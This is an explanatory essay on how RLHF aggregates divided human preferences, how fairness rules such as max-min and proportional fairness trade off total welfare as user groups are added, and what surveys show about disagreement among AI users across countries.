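# How the cost of serving everyone fairly changes as an AI system's user population grows

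## What does it mean to serve everyone fairly with one AI model?

Users of the same AI model may disagree about how blunt medical advice should be, or whether a chatbot should offer an opinion on abortion, but the developer must still choose how the model behaves. Serving everyone fairly means making that choice by a rule that gives each person's wishes due weight. Several such rules exist, but they conflict, and following any of them can have drawbacks. The problem involves both AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

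The simplest arrangement is a global model: one model with the same behaviour for every user.

### How people's choices shape a model

After initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train the model on example questions and answers until it follows instructions. Next, they ask people to choose between answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the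 starting point.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Two contractors typically agreed on about 73% of comparisons. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also rewards models for correct answers on checkable tasks, and AI models supply some of the comparisons. The exact mix of human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public, though Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

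The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If a person values answer a at u(a) and answer b at u(b), the model assumes that

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

where β (beta) sets how sharply choices follow values. Take β = 5. Someone who values the answers at 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better one 73% of the time, and someone who values them at 1 and 0 picks it more than 99% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every value changes nothing. Training a reward model runs this formula backwards: it looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

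This works well for one person who answers the same question repeatedly, because how often she picks an answer shows how strongly she prefers it, but it works less well for a crowd.

### Why one score is already a vote

Suppose half of all users always choose answer a and the other half always choose answer b. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so the reward model gives both the same score, as it would if every user were indifferent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the values of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. When users disagree, fitting the reward model this way amounts to deciding whose preferences prevail, whether or not the developer sees it as a decision.

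Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward-model training ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over opponents, must equal the win rate in the data; otherwise, changing that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual win rate.

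This holds when data is unlimited and the reward model can score each answer independently. Real reward models have to generalise, so their scores for different answers depend on each other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys constructed cases in which a reward model with this dependence ranks answer b above answer a even though everyone prefers a.

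*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the Borda rule with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF leans towards red even though a majority rank blue first. It is arguable whether that is a fault, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last.

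The outcome is harder to defend in Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-admissions example. A chatbot's customers are mostly high-income students, who would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority needs the information badly. The chatbot learns to leave it out because most comparisons favour doing so, and a mild dislike counts as much as a desperate need. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

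Training from written principles still requires someone to combine different people's views of what the principles should be. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) therefore argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

### Welfare and fairness

Welfare is how much people value the answers they receive, averaged across people. Some works use the sum instead, which ranks outcomes the same way for a fixed population. Averaging assumes that everyone's values share a common scale. This is contestable, and much of the theory handles it by fixing everyone's values between 0 and 1.

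Welfare doesn't depend on how value is divided among people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have welfare 2. Max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off person or group as well off as possible, selects the even answer. So does proportional fairness, which selects an outcome if no switch away from it would produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. If we switch from the uneven answer to the even one, half the people lose a third of their value and the other half double theirs, which is a net gain. Switching back produces gains and losses of 50%, which cancel.

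Fairness is free in that example because the averages are equal. Change the 3 to a 4 and it no longer is:

| What the model does | Value to one half | Value to the other half | Welfare | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the uneven answer | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | Highest welfare |
| Tosses a fair coin between the answers | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Proportional fairness |
| Always gives the even answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Max-min fairness |

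*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) introduced a measure, also called the price of fairness, for dividing resources. It is the share of maximum total welfare lost when a fairness rule must be met. Here it is 10% for proportional fairness and 20% for max-min fairness. These figures don't determine which rule to adopt, and a person who cares only about total welfare would reject both rules.

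### Lies and missing information

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what people want. In practice people have to report their preferences, and some may do better by lying. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof, because voting for the answer you like less can only help that answer win. The Borda rule is not strategyproof. In the colour example, if one of the three blue supporters claims to rank red last, red drops from 7 wins to 6 and ties with blue. If a coin toss breaks ties, the lie gives blue an even chance of winning.

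Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people who supply comparisons for RLHF have the same incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the matching definition for these people, and a looser one that allows a gain from lying up to a small limit.

People can honestly report which answer they prefer without revealing how strongly they prefer it. If 51 people in 100 value answer a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the other 49 value b at 1 and a at 0, then a wins narrowly when everyone picks the answer they prefer. A method that follows the majority achieves an average welfare of 0.051, when b would have given 0.49, nearly ten times as much. Distortion is the largest possible ratio, across all populations, between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a method achieves from comparisons alone. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best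 possible welfare. Gölz and colleagues adapted the measure from voting theory to AI alignment. Because distortion measures the worst case, it limits how badly a method can do for any population but may say little about how it does for a typical one.

### One policy or several

A global model is one of several ways to serve a divided population. A personalised model adapts its behaviour to information about the individual user or the user's groups. A national version is adapted to one country's language, law or norms. In federated training, groups train one shared model while each keeps its own data and sends only summaries or updates.

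*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which a single global model achieves half the welfare of a policy that knows each user's type. There are two answers and two equally common types of user. The first type values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, and the second type has the opposite values. If a global model gives the first answer with probability p, the first type gets an average value of p and the second gets 1 − p, so welfare averaged over all users is 1/2 for every p. A policy that knows each user's type gives everyone their preferred answer, so welfare is 1.

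Here, the global model can be fair without reducing welfare, since setting p to 1/2 treats both types alike, satisfies max-min fairness, and gives the same welfare as any other setting. All of the loss comes from serving everyone the same policy, so its size depends on the benchmark. The global model loses half the welfare of the best personalised policy but nothing relative to the best single policy.

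The welfare that national versions achieve depends on where the types live. If each type has its own country, two versions achieve a welfare of 1. If two equally large countries each have an 80% majority, of opposite types, and each version serves its majority, welfare is 0.8 and the minority in each country gets nothing. If both countries are evenly split, welfare is back at 1/2. Federated training changes who holds the data, but the shared model still has one policy for everyone, so welfare stays at 1/2.

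In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. They also warned that such models might still affect the rest of society. The two-type example leaves this out, because its perfect score counts only what people think of their own answers. If the second type cares what the first type reads about vaccines, for example, personalising is worth less than it appears. Halpern and colleagues also worry that personalising narrows what people see and reinforces what they already believe. The example also assumes that the developer already knows each user's type.

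### What "more users" can mean

More people, more groups and more disagreement are different things, though a launch in a new country may bring all of them together.

Here, n is the number of people whose reports shape the model. It can be far smaller than the number of users, and for InstructGPT it was about 40. Lambert lists the minimum number of people needed to represent a population among the field's open questions. Even when every user's report counts, new users may bring the same mix of views as existing ones. In the two-type example, increasing the users of each type from a hundred to a million does not change any average.

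The number of groups, G, depends partly on how people are divided. Splitting the first type into Spanish speakers and Portuguese speakers who want the same thing raises G from two to three without adding a conflict. Adding a third type that wants a third answer also raises G to three, but it creates a new conflict. Groups can also overlap, since one person may belong to a language group, a religion and a profession.

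Heterogeneity is how differently people value the same answers, and it can change while n and G stay fixed. If the two types value the answers at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), a single policy still yields welfare of 1/2, but knowing each user's type now raises it only to 0.6, because the two types' values differ less.

Losses of welfare also need to be separated by cause. Fairness causes the 10% or 20% loss in the table above, while missing information causes the drop from 0.49 to 0.051 when 51 lukewarm people outvote 49 keen ones. A developer could try to prevent that drop by asking people how much they care, but then everyone has a reason to claim they care as much as possible. If the developer returns to simple votes to remove that temptation, welfare falls by the same amount, but incentives are now the cause.

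Finally, serving everyone fairly takes money and computing. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and much of the data developers buy is never used in a final model. In 2022, the RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's initial training, but the training that follows that initial stage has since come to need far more computing. Limiting spending can also keep developers from seeing how much people disagree. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, and they acknowledged that labelling examples several times could have shown where their contractors disagreed.

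## How much do users disagree, and does disagreement grow as more people join?

About 40 contractors supplied the comparisons behind InstructGPT. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, up from about 700 million in July 2025. The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI's 2025 usage study counted account holders by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

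### Where the users are

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* uses a wider measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft estimates this share from data its own software collects, adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. In the second quarter of 2026 the worldwide share was 18.8%, according to a summary of Microsoft's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 33.0% in the United States and above 70% in the United Arab Emirates. It averaged 28.8% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, a gap half a percentage point wider than in the first quarter.

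The North has the higher rate, but far more people live in the South. If Microsoft weights its averages by population, the three figures imply that the South has about four in five working-age people and roughly two-thirds of AI users.

India has overtaken the United States as ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, and its user base has doubled since January 2026, an OpenAI executive said in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*. The executive gave no total, but India already had more than 100 million weekly users in February, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026). If January's figure was close to that, India now has about 200 million weekly users, or about a sixth of ChatGPT's total.

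More than half of active users now mainly write to ChatGPT in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, health and education.

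### What people choose when they compare answers

The early tests of whose views models express took their human data from opinion polls. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built one such test, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. These tests give a model survey questions and compare its answers with people's. This method is cheap, but the survey questions aren't about AI, and it is hard to know how national pride, for example, translates into a preference between two chatbot answers. Models also often express different values in a survey than when they write freely.

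*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk and colleagues, collected people's judgements of actual AI answers. The 1,500 participants described themselves and how they thought an AI should behave, then held conversations on subjects they chose, often controversial ones. Several of 21 models answered the opening message, the participant scored the answers, and the top-scoring model continued the conversation. PRISM links each score to the participant's profile, so it is useful for studying individuals. But because participants wrote their own questions, two of them almost never judged the same answers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up, uses the data for experiments on personalised training.

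Measuring disagreement directly requires many people to judge the same answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in a survey for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and they also released a separate dataset called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Zhang and colleagues' survey | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 5 |
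| Language | 99% English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | The same five; 66% not English |
| Who wrote the questions | Participants | Researchers | Both |
| People per question | 1 | About 5,000 | At least 10, for 2,582 questions |
| Comparisons per person | 19 (median) | Up to 20 | 67 (median) |

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four answers to each. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

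Most of the requests measured people on one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel had drawn from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. On the first scale, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. The second scale was scored the same way. Each person's average scores gave their position on both scales. In all five countries people clustered around the middle, but a substantial number fell into each of the four corners formed by the two scales.

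Models differed much less than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, and in English nearly all the answers expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

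The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike what models normally write. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How similar answers hide disagreement

If a grieving user asks for comfort and all four candidate answers are secular, a religious user and an atheist may well pick the same one, and the data will show agreement. Recruiting ten times as many people won't reveal who would have preferred a religious answer, because the choices don't include one.

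Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, on average across models. Asking for four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether training could pick up a preference from such data. They took opening questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o play users with fixed preferences, such as always choosing the more traditional or the more secular answer. Models trained on PRISM's original answers beat their untrained versions only about as often as expected by chance, even though those answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on deliberately varied answers from a single model won around 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so these win rates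 are a poor guide to how people would judge the answers. But they do show that a dataset can fail to capture a preference even when it includes people who hold that preference.

### Separating disagreement from noise

People also pick different answers because they are rushed or indifferent. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. That rate could arise if opinion split 84 to 16 on every question and everyone chose their favourite, or if all the contractors had identical values and each picked the better answer 84% of the time. Preferences differ only in the first case, and researchers would have to ask the same person the same question more than once to tell the two cases apart.

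The same problem affects the five-country survey. Each participant saw about 14 requests that tested the two scales, so perhaps seven for each. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would have a one in four chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a scale. So some of the spread that Zhang and colleagues found within countries must be noise, and random choice would produce a similar cluster around the middle. Community Alignment can better separate real disagreement from noise because it has more choices from each person.

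### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

Statisticians split disagreement into two parts using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If each person has a score, then

total variance = Σ w(c) × (mean(c) − overall mean)² + Σ w(c) × variance(c)

where w(c) is country c's share of the people, and mean(c) and variance(c) describe the scores inside that country. The first sum is the variation between countries, and the second is the variation within them. Dividing the first sum by the total gives the between-country share.

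If we score the two types of user from earlier, who want opposite answers, as 1 and 0, then two equally large countries with opposite 80% majorities have means of 0.8 and 0.2, and the overall mean is 0.5. The variance between countries is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance within each is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so 36% of the total lies between countries. That share is 100% if each type has its own country and zero if both countries are evenly divided. National versions gave welfare of 0.8, 1 and 0.5 in those three cases, so they help more when more of the disagreement lies between countries.

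For everyday requests, differences between countries seem to account for a small share of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that score distributions looked much the same in all five countries, and that the two scales did not explain variation between countries. They don't report a percentage. Noise lowers the between-country share because it adds to the differences among individuals but mostly cancels out in an average over 3,000 people. But it can't explain why the country averages were so close.

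This is surprising, since Inglehart and Welzel chose these scales because they explained so much of the variation between countries. But the World Values Survey asks how important God is in people's lives and whether abortion is ever justifiable, while Zhang and colleagues asked for help with things like travel plans and wedding toasts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their requests were too ordinary and non-political to bring out national differences. If they are right, an assistant could need little national adaptation for most of its work but a good deal for questions about religion or sex.

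The total also depends on how countries are weighted. With 3,000 people from each, Italy counts as much as India. Weighting by users would give disagreements within India far more influence.

### Whether disagreement grows with the population

Disagreement stays the same if newcomers have the same mix of views as existing users, but it can rise or fall if their mix is different. Suppose 80% of existing users want blunt medical advice and only 20% of newcomers do. At first, two random users disagree 32% of the time. This rises to 50% when newcomers make up half the population, then falls to 44% when they outnumber the original users by four to one, because most users now don't want blunt advice. However many people join, disagreement can't exceed 1 − 1/m when there are m possible answers, which is 50% for two answers.

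Rare opinions keep appearing as more people join, long after the average has settled. An opinion that one person in 1,000 holds has a 4% chance of turning up among 40 contractors and a 78% chance among 1,500 people. Rare opinions barely change the average, but they can matter a lot to max-min fairness, which depends on whoever is worst off.

ChatGPT's mix of users has changed. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyses data that OpenAI released in October. Users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of requests in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from people aged 65 and over tripled, from 0.9% to 2.7%.

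When a group makes up a share q of the population and its average score differs from everyone else's by d, that difference adds q(1 − q)d² to the total variance in scores, and the amount is largest when q is one half. If d has stayed the same for each group, the shift in gender raised the between-gender part of disagreement by only about 2%, because the two groups were already close to equal in size, while the part due to the over-65s nearly tripled. The over-65s' part is still only about a tenth of what it would be if they were half of all users.

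The five-country survey supports the same conclusion. If Americans and Indians have nearly the same spread of preferences about everyday answers, adding Indian users to an American population will leave the overall spread almost unchanged. So for ordinary requests, disagreement probably levels off early, perhaps with the first large country. On questions like those in the World Values Survey, each culturally distant country could still add disagreement, up to the limit. Each of these datasets is a snapshot, so a firmer answer would require asking users the same questions at several stages of growth.

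People's requests have also changed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the work-related share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, according to Rijo, and the share seeking help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. People are more likely to agree on whether code runs than on how to handle a family quarrel, so disagreement over ChatGPT's answers may have risen for reasons largely unrelated to the number of users.

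### Who and what the surveys miss

The samples don't match the people who now use AI. PRISM recruited English-speaking crowdworkers. None of Zhang and colleagues' five countries is in Africa, where ChatGPT is growing especially quickly, and their five languages don't include Spanish or Arabic. OpenAI's usage data excludes business accounts, under-18s and anyone who has refused to let the company train on their conversations. This last group may well have unusual views about how an AI should behave. Microsoft estimates that four in five working-age people don't use AI, and those who start next may differ from current users.

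A person's choice in a survey also doesn't directly measure the value they would get from the answer. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey judged replies to somebody else's request. A person on good terms with her mother may choose one piece of advice about talking to her, but want very different advice after a falling-out.

A single choice also doesn't show how much someone cares, and the five-country survey asked each participant about each request only once. PRISM's numerical scores give some indication of this from a single question, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

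## How much total welfare does a fairness rule give up as groups are added?

A fairness rule gives up no total welfare when every group wants the same answer, and the same can be true when every group wants a different one. Suppose nine equally large groups each value their own favourite answer at 1 and the other eight at 0. A model that gives each answer a ninth of the time produces the same total welfare as one that always gives a single group's favourite.

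The cases with large losses lie in between. Suppose five of the nine groups share a favourite answer and the other four each want a different one. Always giving the popular answer produces a total welfare of 5. Under max-min fairness, the model gives each of the five answers a fifth of the time, so every group gets 0.2 and the total falls to 1.8, a loss of 64%. This is the largest possible loss for nine groups under the conditions Bertsimas and colleagues set when they introduced the price of fairness.

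### The highest possible price

Bertsimas and colleagues count individual players, whereas here each player is one of G equally large groups. A group's value is its members' average.

Their main theorem has two conditions. The set of outcomes the decision-maker can achieve must be convex and compact. Convex means that any mix of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, and compact means, roughly, that values are bounded and the best outcome can be reached exactly. Every group must also have the same maximum, meaning that each would get the same value if the decision-maker cared about nobody else. The price then has a ceiling that depends only on G:

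- max-min fairness: 1 − 4G/(G + 1)²
- proportional fairness: 1 − (2√G − 1)/G

| Groups | Highest price of max-min fairness | Highest price of proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

When G is large, max-min fairness is sure to keep only about 4/G of the highest total, while proportional fairness keeps about 2/√G.

The max-min ceiling has a short proof. If each of G groups has a maximum of 1, and φ is the highest value that all groups can have at once, then the fair total is at least Gφ. Because the achievable set is convex, the groups can be given weights that add up to 1 such that the weighted sum of their values never exceeds φ. No group's weight can be larger than φ, because the weighted sum would then exceed φ when that group got its maximum of 1.

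To maximize the total, an allocation could give some groups their full value of 1 and the rest nothing. The groups that get 1 can have a combined weight of at most φ, so the others have a combined weight of at least 1 − φ. Each of those has a weight of at most φ, so there must be at least (1 − φ)/φ of them. The total is therefore at most G + 1 − 1/φ, and giving some groups part of their value doesn't change this limit. Dividing Gφ by this limit gives the share of welfare that remains under the fairness rule. That share is smallest when φ = 2/(G + 1), where it equals 4G/(G + 1)².

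In the nine-group example, φ equals this worst value, 0.2. Bertsimas and colleagues reached the ceiling with a communication network in which some clients' traffic crosses every link. Serving one of those clients takes capacity from every client who uses only one link. The four dissenting groups have the same effect, because each one's favourite answer displaces an answer that five groups like.

The proof for proportional fairness also uses a weighted limit, but the worst case has a different mix of groups. With 100 groups, it occurs when 10 share a favourite answer and the other 90 each want a different one. Proportional fairness then gives the popular answer a tenth of the time, and total welfare falls from 10 to 1.9.

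*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) later gave the exact ceiling on the welfare loss under proportional fairness. The original formula matches it only when G is a perfect square. For two groups, the exact ceiling is 6.7%, compared with 8.6% from the original formula. The other figures in the table change by less than a percentage point.

### What changes when everyone shares a model

Each new network client leaves less bandwidth for the rest, but an AI model's answer isn't used up when one group receives it. A new group that likes the model's existing answers therefore adds to total welfare without taking anything from other groups. Groups compete only where they want different answers to the same prompt.

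The ceilings still apply to a shared model as long as it can mix its answers, either at random or by favouring different groups on different prompts. Without mixing, the welfare loss can be close to 100% even for two groups. Suppose each group values its own favourite answer at 1, the other group's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 0.05. If the model must always give the same answer, max-min fairness selects the compromise, which loses 90% of the welfare. Alternating between the favourites would give each group 0.5 on average and lose nothing, but it may be unacceptable on a question such as whether the model should help users find an abortion clinic.

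Real groups also differ in size. Suppose 90% of users want one answer and 10% want the opposite. Always giving the majority's answer produces an average welfare of 0.9. Max-min fairness gives each answer half the time, which lowers the average to 0.5, a loss of 44%. Proportional fairness has the same result if it weights each group equally. If it weights each person equally, the model gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, and the loss is 9%.

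A larger group can contribute more to total welfare, so a group's size can be treated as the maximum welfare it could receive. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives exact upper limits on the share of total welfare lost when these maxima differ. For two groups split 90–10, the limit is 44% under both rules. The limits are highest when one group has nearly all of the potential welfare. With G groups, they then approach 1 − 1/G, which is 50% for two groups and 99% for a hundred.

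These results use a version of max-min fairness that compares each group's value with the most that group could get. A rule that compares the values directly can cost more. Suppose policy A gives 1 to every group except the last, which gets 0, while policy B gives 0.2 to everyone. The last group might speak a language that the model handles poorly, for example, so that only very simple answers are of any use to it. Max-min fairness selects B because its lowest value is 0.2 rather than 0. The total falls from G − 1 to 0.2G, so the price is

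1 − 0.2G/(G − 1)

Mixing the policies doesn't help, since any use of A makes the last group worse off. It does change the result for the other two rules below:

| Rule | 2 groups | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness, comparing values directly | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| Max-min fairness, comparing shares of each group's maximum | 33% | 43% | 44% |
| Proportional fairness | 38% | 10% | 1% |

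Proportional fairness gives up less total welfare as groups are added because it protects the last group less. That group gets 0.125 when there are two groups and 0.0025 when there are a hundred.

The top row rises from 60% to 80% because every added group prefers A, so the share of people who lose from B grows. The number of groups isn't really the cause, since two groups with 99% and 1% of the population would produce the same 80%. If a developer relabels the 99% as 99 separate groups with identical preferences, the max-min choice and average welfare per person stay the same. But proportional fairness gives up about 50% of welfare when the majority counts as one group and 1% when it counts as 99, so whoever draws the group boundaries has a lot of influence over the outcome.

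Adding people with the same mix of views doesn't change the share of total welfare that a fairness rule gives up. Adding groups raises the maximum possible share, but the actual share rises only if the new groups make the conflict more lopsided.

### Training models for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) applied max-min fairness to language models. Its method groups people by their choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

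They also proved that with a single reward model, a distinctive group must get less than it would from a model trained for it alone. The minimum gap is proportional to ε(1 − q), where q is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. The number of groups doesn't appear in the formula. Once a group's share is small, shrinking it further has little effect on the minimum gap, since going from 10% to 1% raises 1 − q only from 0.9 to 0.99.

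In their larger experiment, GPT-4 played users from three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. It also judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates for each pair of groups, with the majority (where there is one) first:

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56% / 52% | 54% / 54% | 56% / 53% |
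| One reward model, 10:1 majority | 55% / 45% | 54% / 46% | 56% / 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58% / 60% | 55% / 56% | 58% / 56% |

MaxMin-RLHF improved the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the model trained on 10:1 data, with no apparent loss for the majority. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training their group reward models on evenly divided users, so the first row is the closer comparison, and against it the minority gained only 2 to 8 points. The test had just 50 prompts, so each prompt counts for 2 points, and most of the differences for the majority are about that size.

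The fairness rule plausibly gave up no total welfare here, because the groups' wishes may have been compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The upper limits in the earlier table are for groups that can't be satisfied together.

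Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained a language model on people's choices without a reward model. Their algorithm gives a group more weight as the model's errors in predicting that group's choices accumulate, so later updates concentrate on the groups it predicts worst. On opinion data from several countries, this reduced the worst group's error and also improved accuracy. But the prompt included the user's group, so the model could learn a different answer for each one, and the result doesn't measure how much welfare fairness gives up when a model must give every group the same answer. High error can also mean that a group's choices are noisy rather than that the model serves it badly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer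 a blended objective.

Small minorities are a problem for MaxMin-RLHF because each group's reward model learns only from that group's data. When Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the minority came close to parity with the majority only once it supplied about 20% of the data. In their own method, all groups share part of the reward model, so a small group can benefit from what it has in common with the others.

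One test used maths problems, with a majority that wanted brief solutions and a minority that wanted detailed, Socratic ones. Training with the true rewards gave the minority a score of 0.415. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.137 and the shared method 0.288. At 20%, MaxMin-RLHF was slightly ahead, at 0.296 to 0.270. So some of the welfare that a fairness rule appears to give up is lost because the system doesn't know what the minority wants, and this loss can shrink as a small group supplies more data.

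Reward models make it harder to identify the worst-off group. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model fits the comparisons equally well but can change which group appears worst off. Any method that compares groups' rewards therefore needs a common scale, which comparison data can't provide. One option is Bertsimas and colleagues' solution of measuring each group against its own maximum, but this treats a group that cares slightly about an answer the same as one that cares intensely.

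*MPO* (2025) relates the max-min approach to ordinary training on a weighted average of groups' rewards. *MPO* shows that the two objectives coincide if the weights always move to whatever makes the average lowest, which puts all the weight on the worst-off group. Most of the methods published in 2026 use less extreme weights or keep the groups' preferences apart:

- *TriAlign* (2026) adds a term based on Nash social welfare, the product of the groups' values. Maximising that product is equivalent to proportional fairness when outcomes can be mixed.
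- *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) puts fairness constraints on the reward model itself and describes a formal trade-off between those constraints and the reward model's accuracy.
- *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) separates the training of rewards for different kinds of preference, so that a group's influence no longer depends on how much data it supplies. In a controlled experiment this narrowed the gaps between groups and improved accuracy across them.

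Training a model to maximise the lowest group score may not produce the highest possible one. In the federated experiments of *APPA* (2026), this max-min approach gave groups similar scores, but both the lowest score and the average were below those from a method that adjusted the weights gradually. In theory no policy can have a higher minimum than the max-min policy, so the shortfall must come from imperfect training or imperfect rewards. A developer who used that experiment to measure the welfare lost to fairness would overestimate it.

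The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues all used two groups. Testing whether the welfare loss rises with the number of groups would require training on, say, 2, 10 and 50 groups, with the same amount of data per group and the same degree of conflict between groups.

### Do the worst cases exaggerate?

A fairness rule for 100 groups loses 96% of total welfare only when about half the groups agree on an answer and each of the others wants something that nobody else values. The five-country survey described earlier suggests that everyday requests rarely create this conflict, since preferences were spread similarly in every country and many people preferred balanced answers. Studies of particular problems have also found small losses. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites work by Dickerson and colleagues that found a small loss in the standard model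 of kidney exchange.

A fairness rule can cause a large loss even when the groups are similar. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) studied a lender that chooses applicants from two groups. A loan tends to raise the credit score of someone likely to repay and lower the score of someone likely to default. The fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions. If the lender decides only once, a strict limit can eliminate nearly all of the profit, even when the two groups start with almost identical scores.

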